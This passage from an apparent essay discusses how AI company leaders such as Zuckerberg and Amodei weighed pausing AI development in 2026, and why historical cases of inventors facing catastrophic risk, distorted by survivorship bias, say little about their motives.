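Meta's history suggests that customers and courts respond slowly even to ordinary harms. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that in August the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had misled people about the dangers its social media posed to children. People had used the products for years by then. The settlement is about an eighth of the $145 billion that Meta planned to spend on computing in 2026.

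Meta released two stronger models in October, and Zuckerberg again rejected a slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, called this a weakest-link problem, in which if one company refuses to slow down, the others could effectively not slow down either. That was too pessimistic, since Anthropic announced its delay seven weeks later without Meta's agreement. But competition may well explain why the delay was so short. The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, whereas in Gan's model the companies themselves would prefer a common rule that slowed them by more than four years. Under the timing formula, a selfish 40-year-old would wait about 13 years if the risk were 20%.

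Leaders who act this way may privately believe the risk is much lower than the figures they quote, or may think a longer pause would only let someone else take the lead. Amodei openly gives the second reason. He still considers stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. The incidents of the summer and concern for other people explain why he wanted more caution, but rivalry seems to limit how long he can maintain it.

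### What these cases cannot show

Motives are hard to identify when the inventor would die with everyone else, because the same action protects her and them. Inventors seldom record why they decided something, and when they do, they usually have an audience. Compton wrote his memoir 14 years after his talk with Oppenheimer. Amodei writes for regulators, investors, possible recruits and the public. The calculations of what a risk is worth to one person help a little, since they can show that self-interest was too weak to explain a decision that required a sacrifice. They cannot show which other motive explains it.

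The cases are also unrepresentative. Historians know about Teller's worry because the project continued and became famous. If an inventor noticed a terrible danger in 1950 and quietly changed subject, probably nobody has heard of her, so the known cases make inventors look more reckless than they are. The cases also leave out inventors who never noticed a danger and were lucky, which has the opposite effect.

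Nobody could study a case that ended in extinction. Suppose that in each of 1,000 worlds, inventors take ten risks, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 350 of the worlds would survive. Historians in those worlds would find that all ten risks had turned out well, and they might conclude that inventors can be trusted with such decisions. But their record of survival would be the same if the inventors had been careful.
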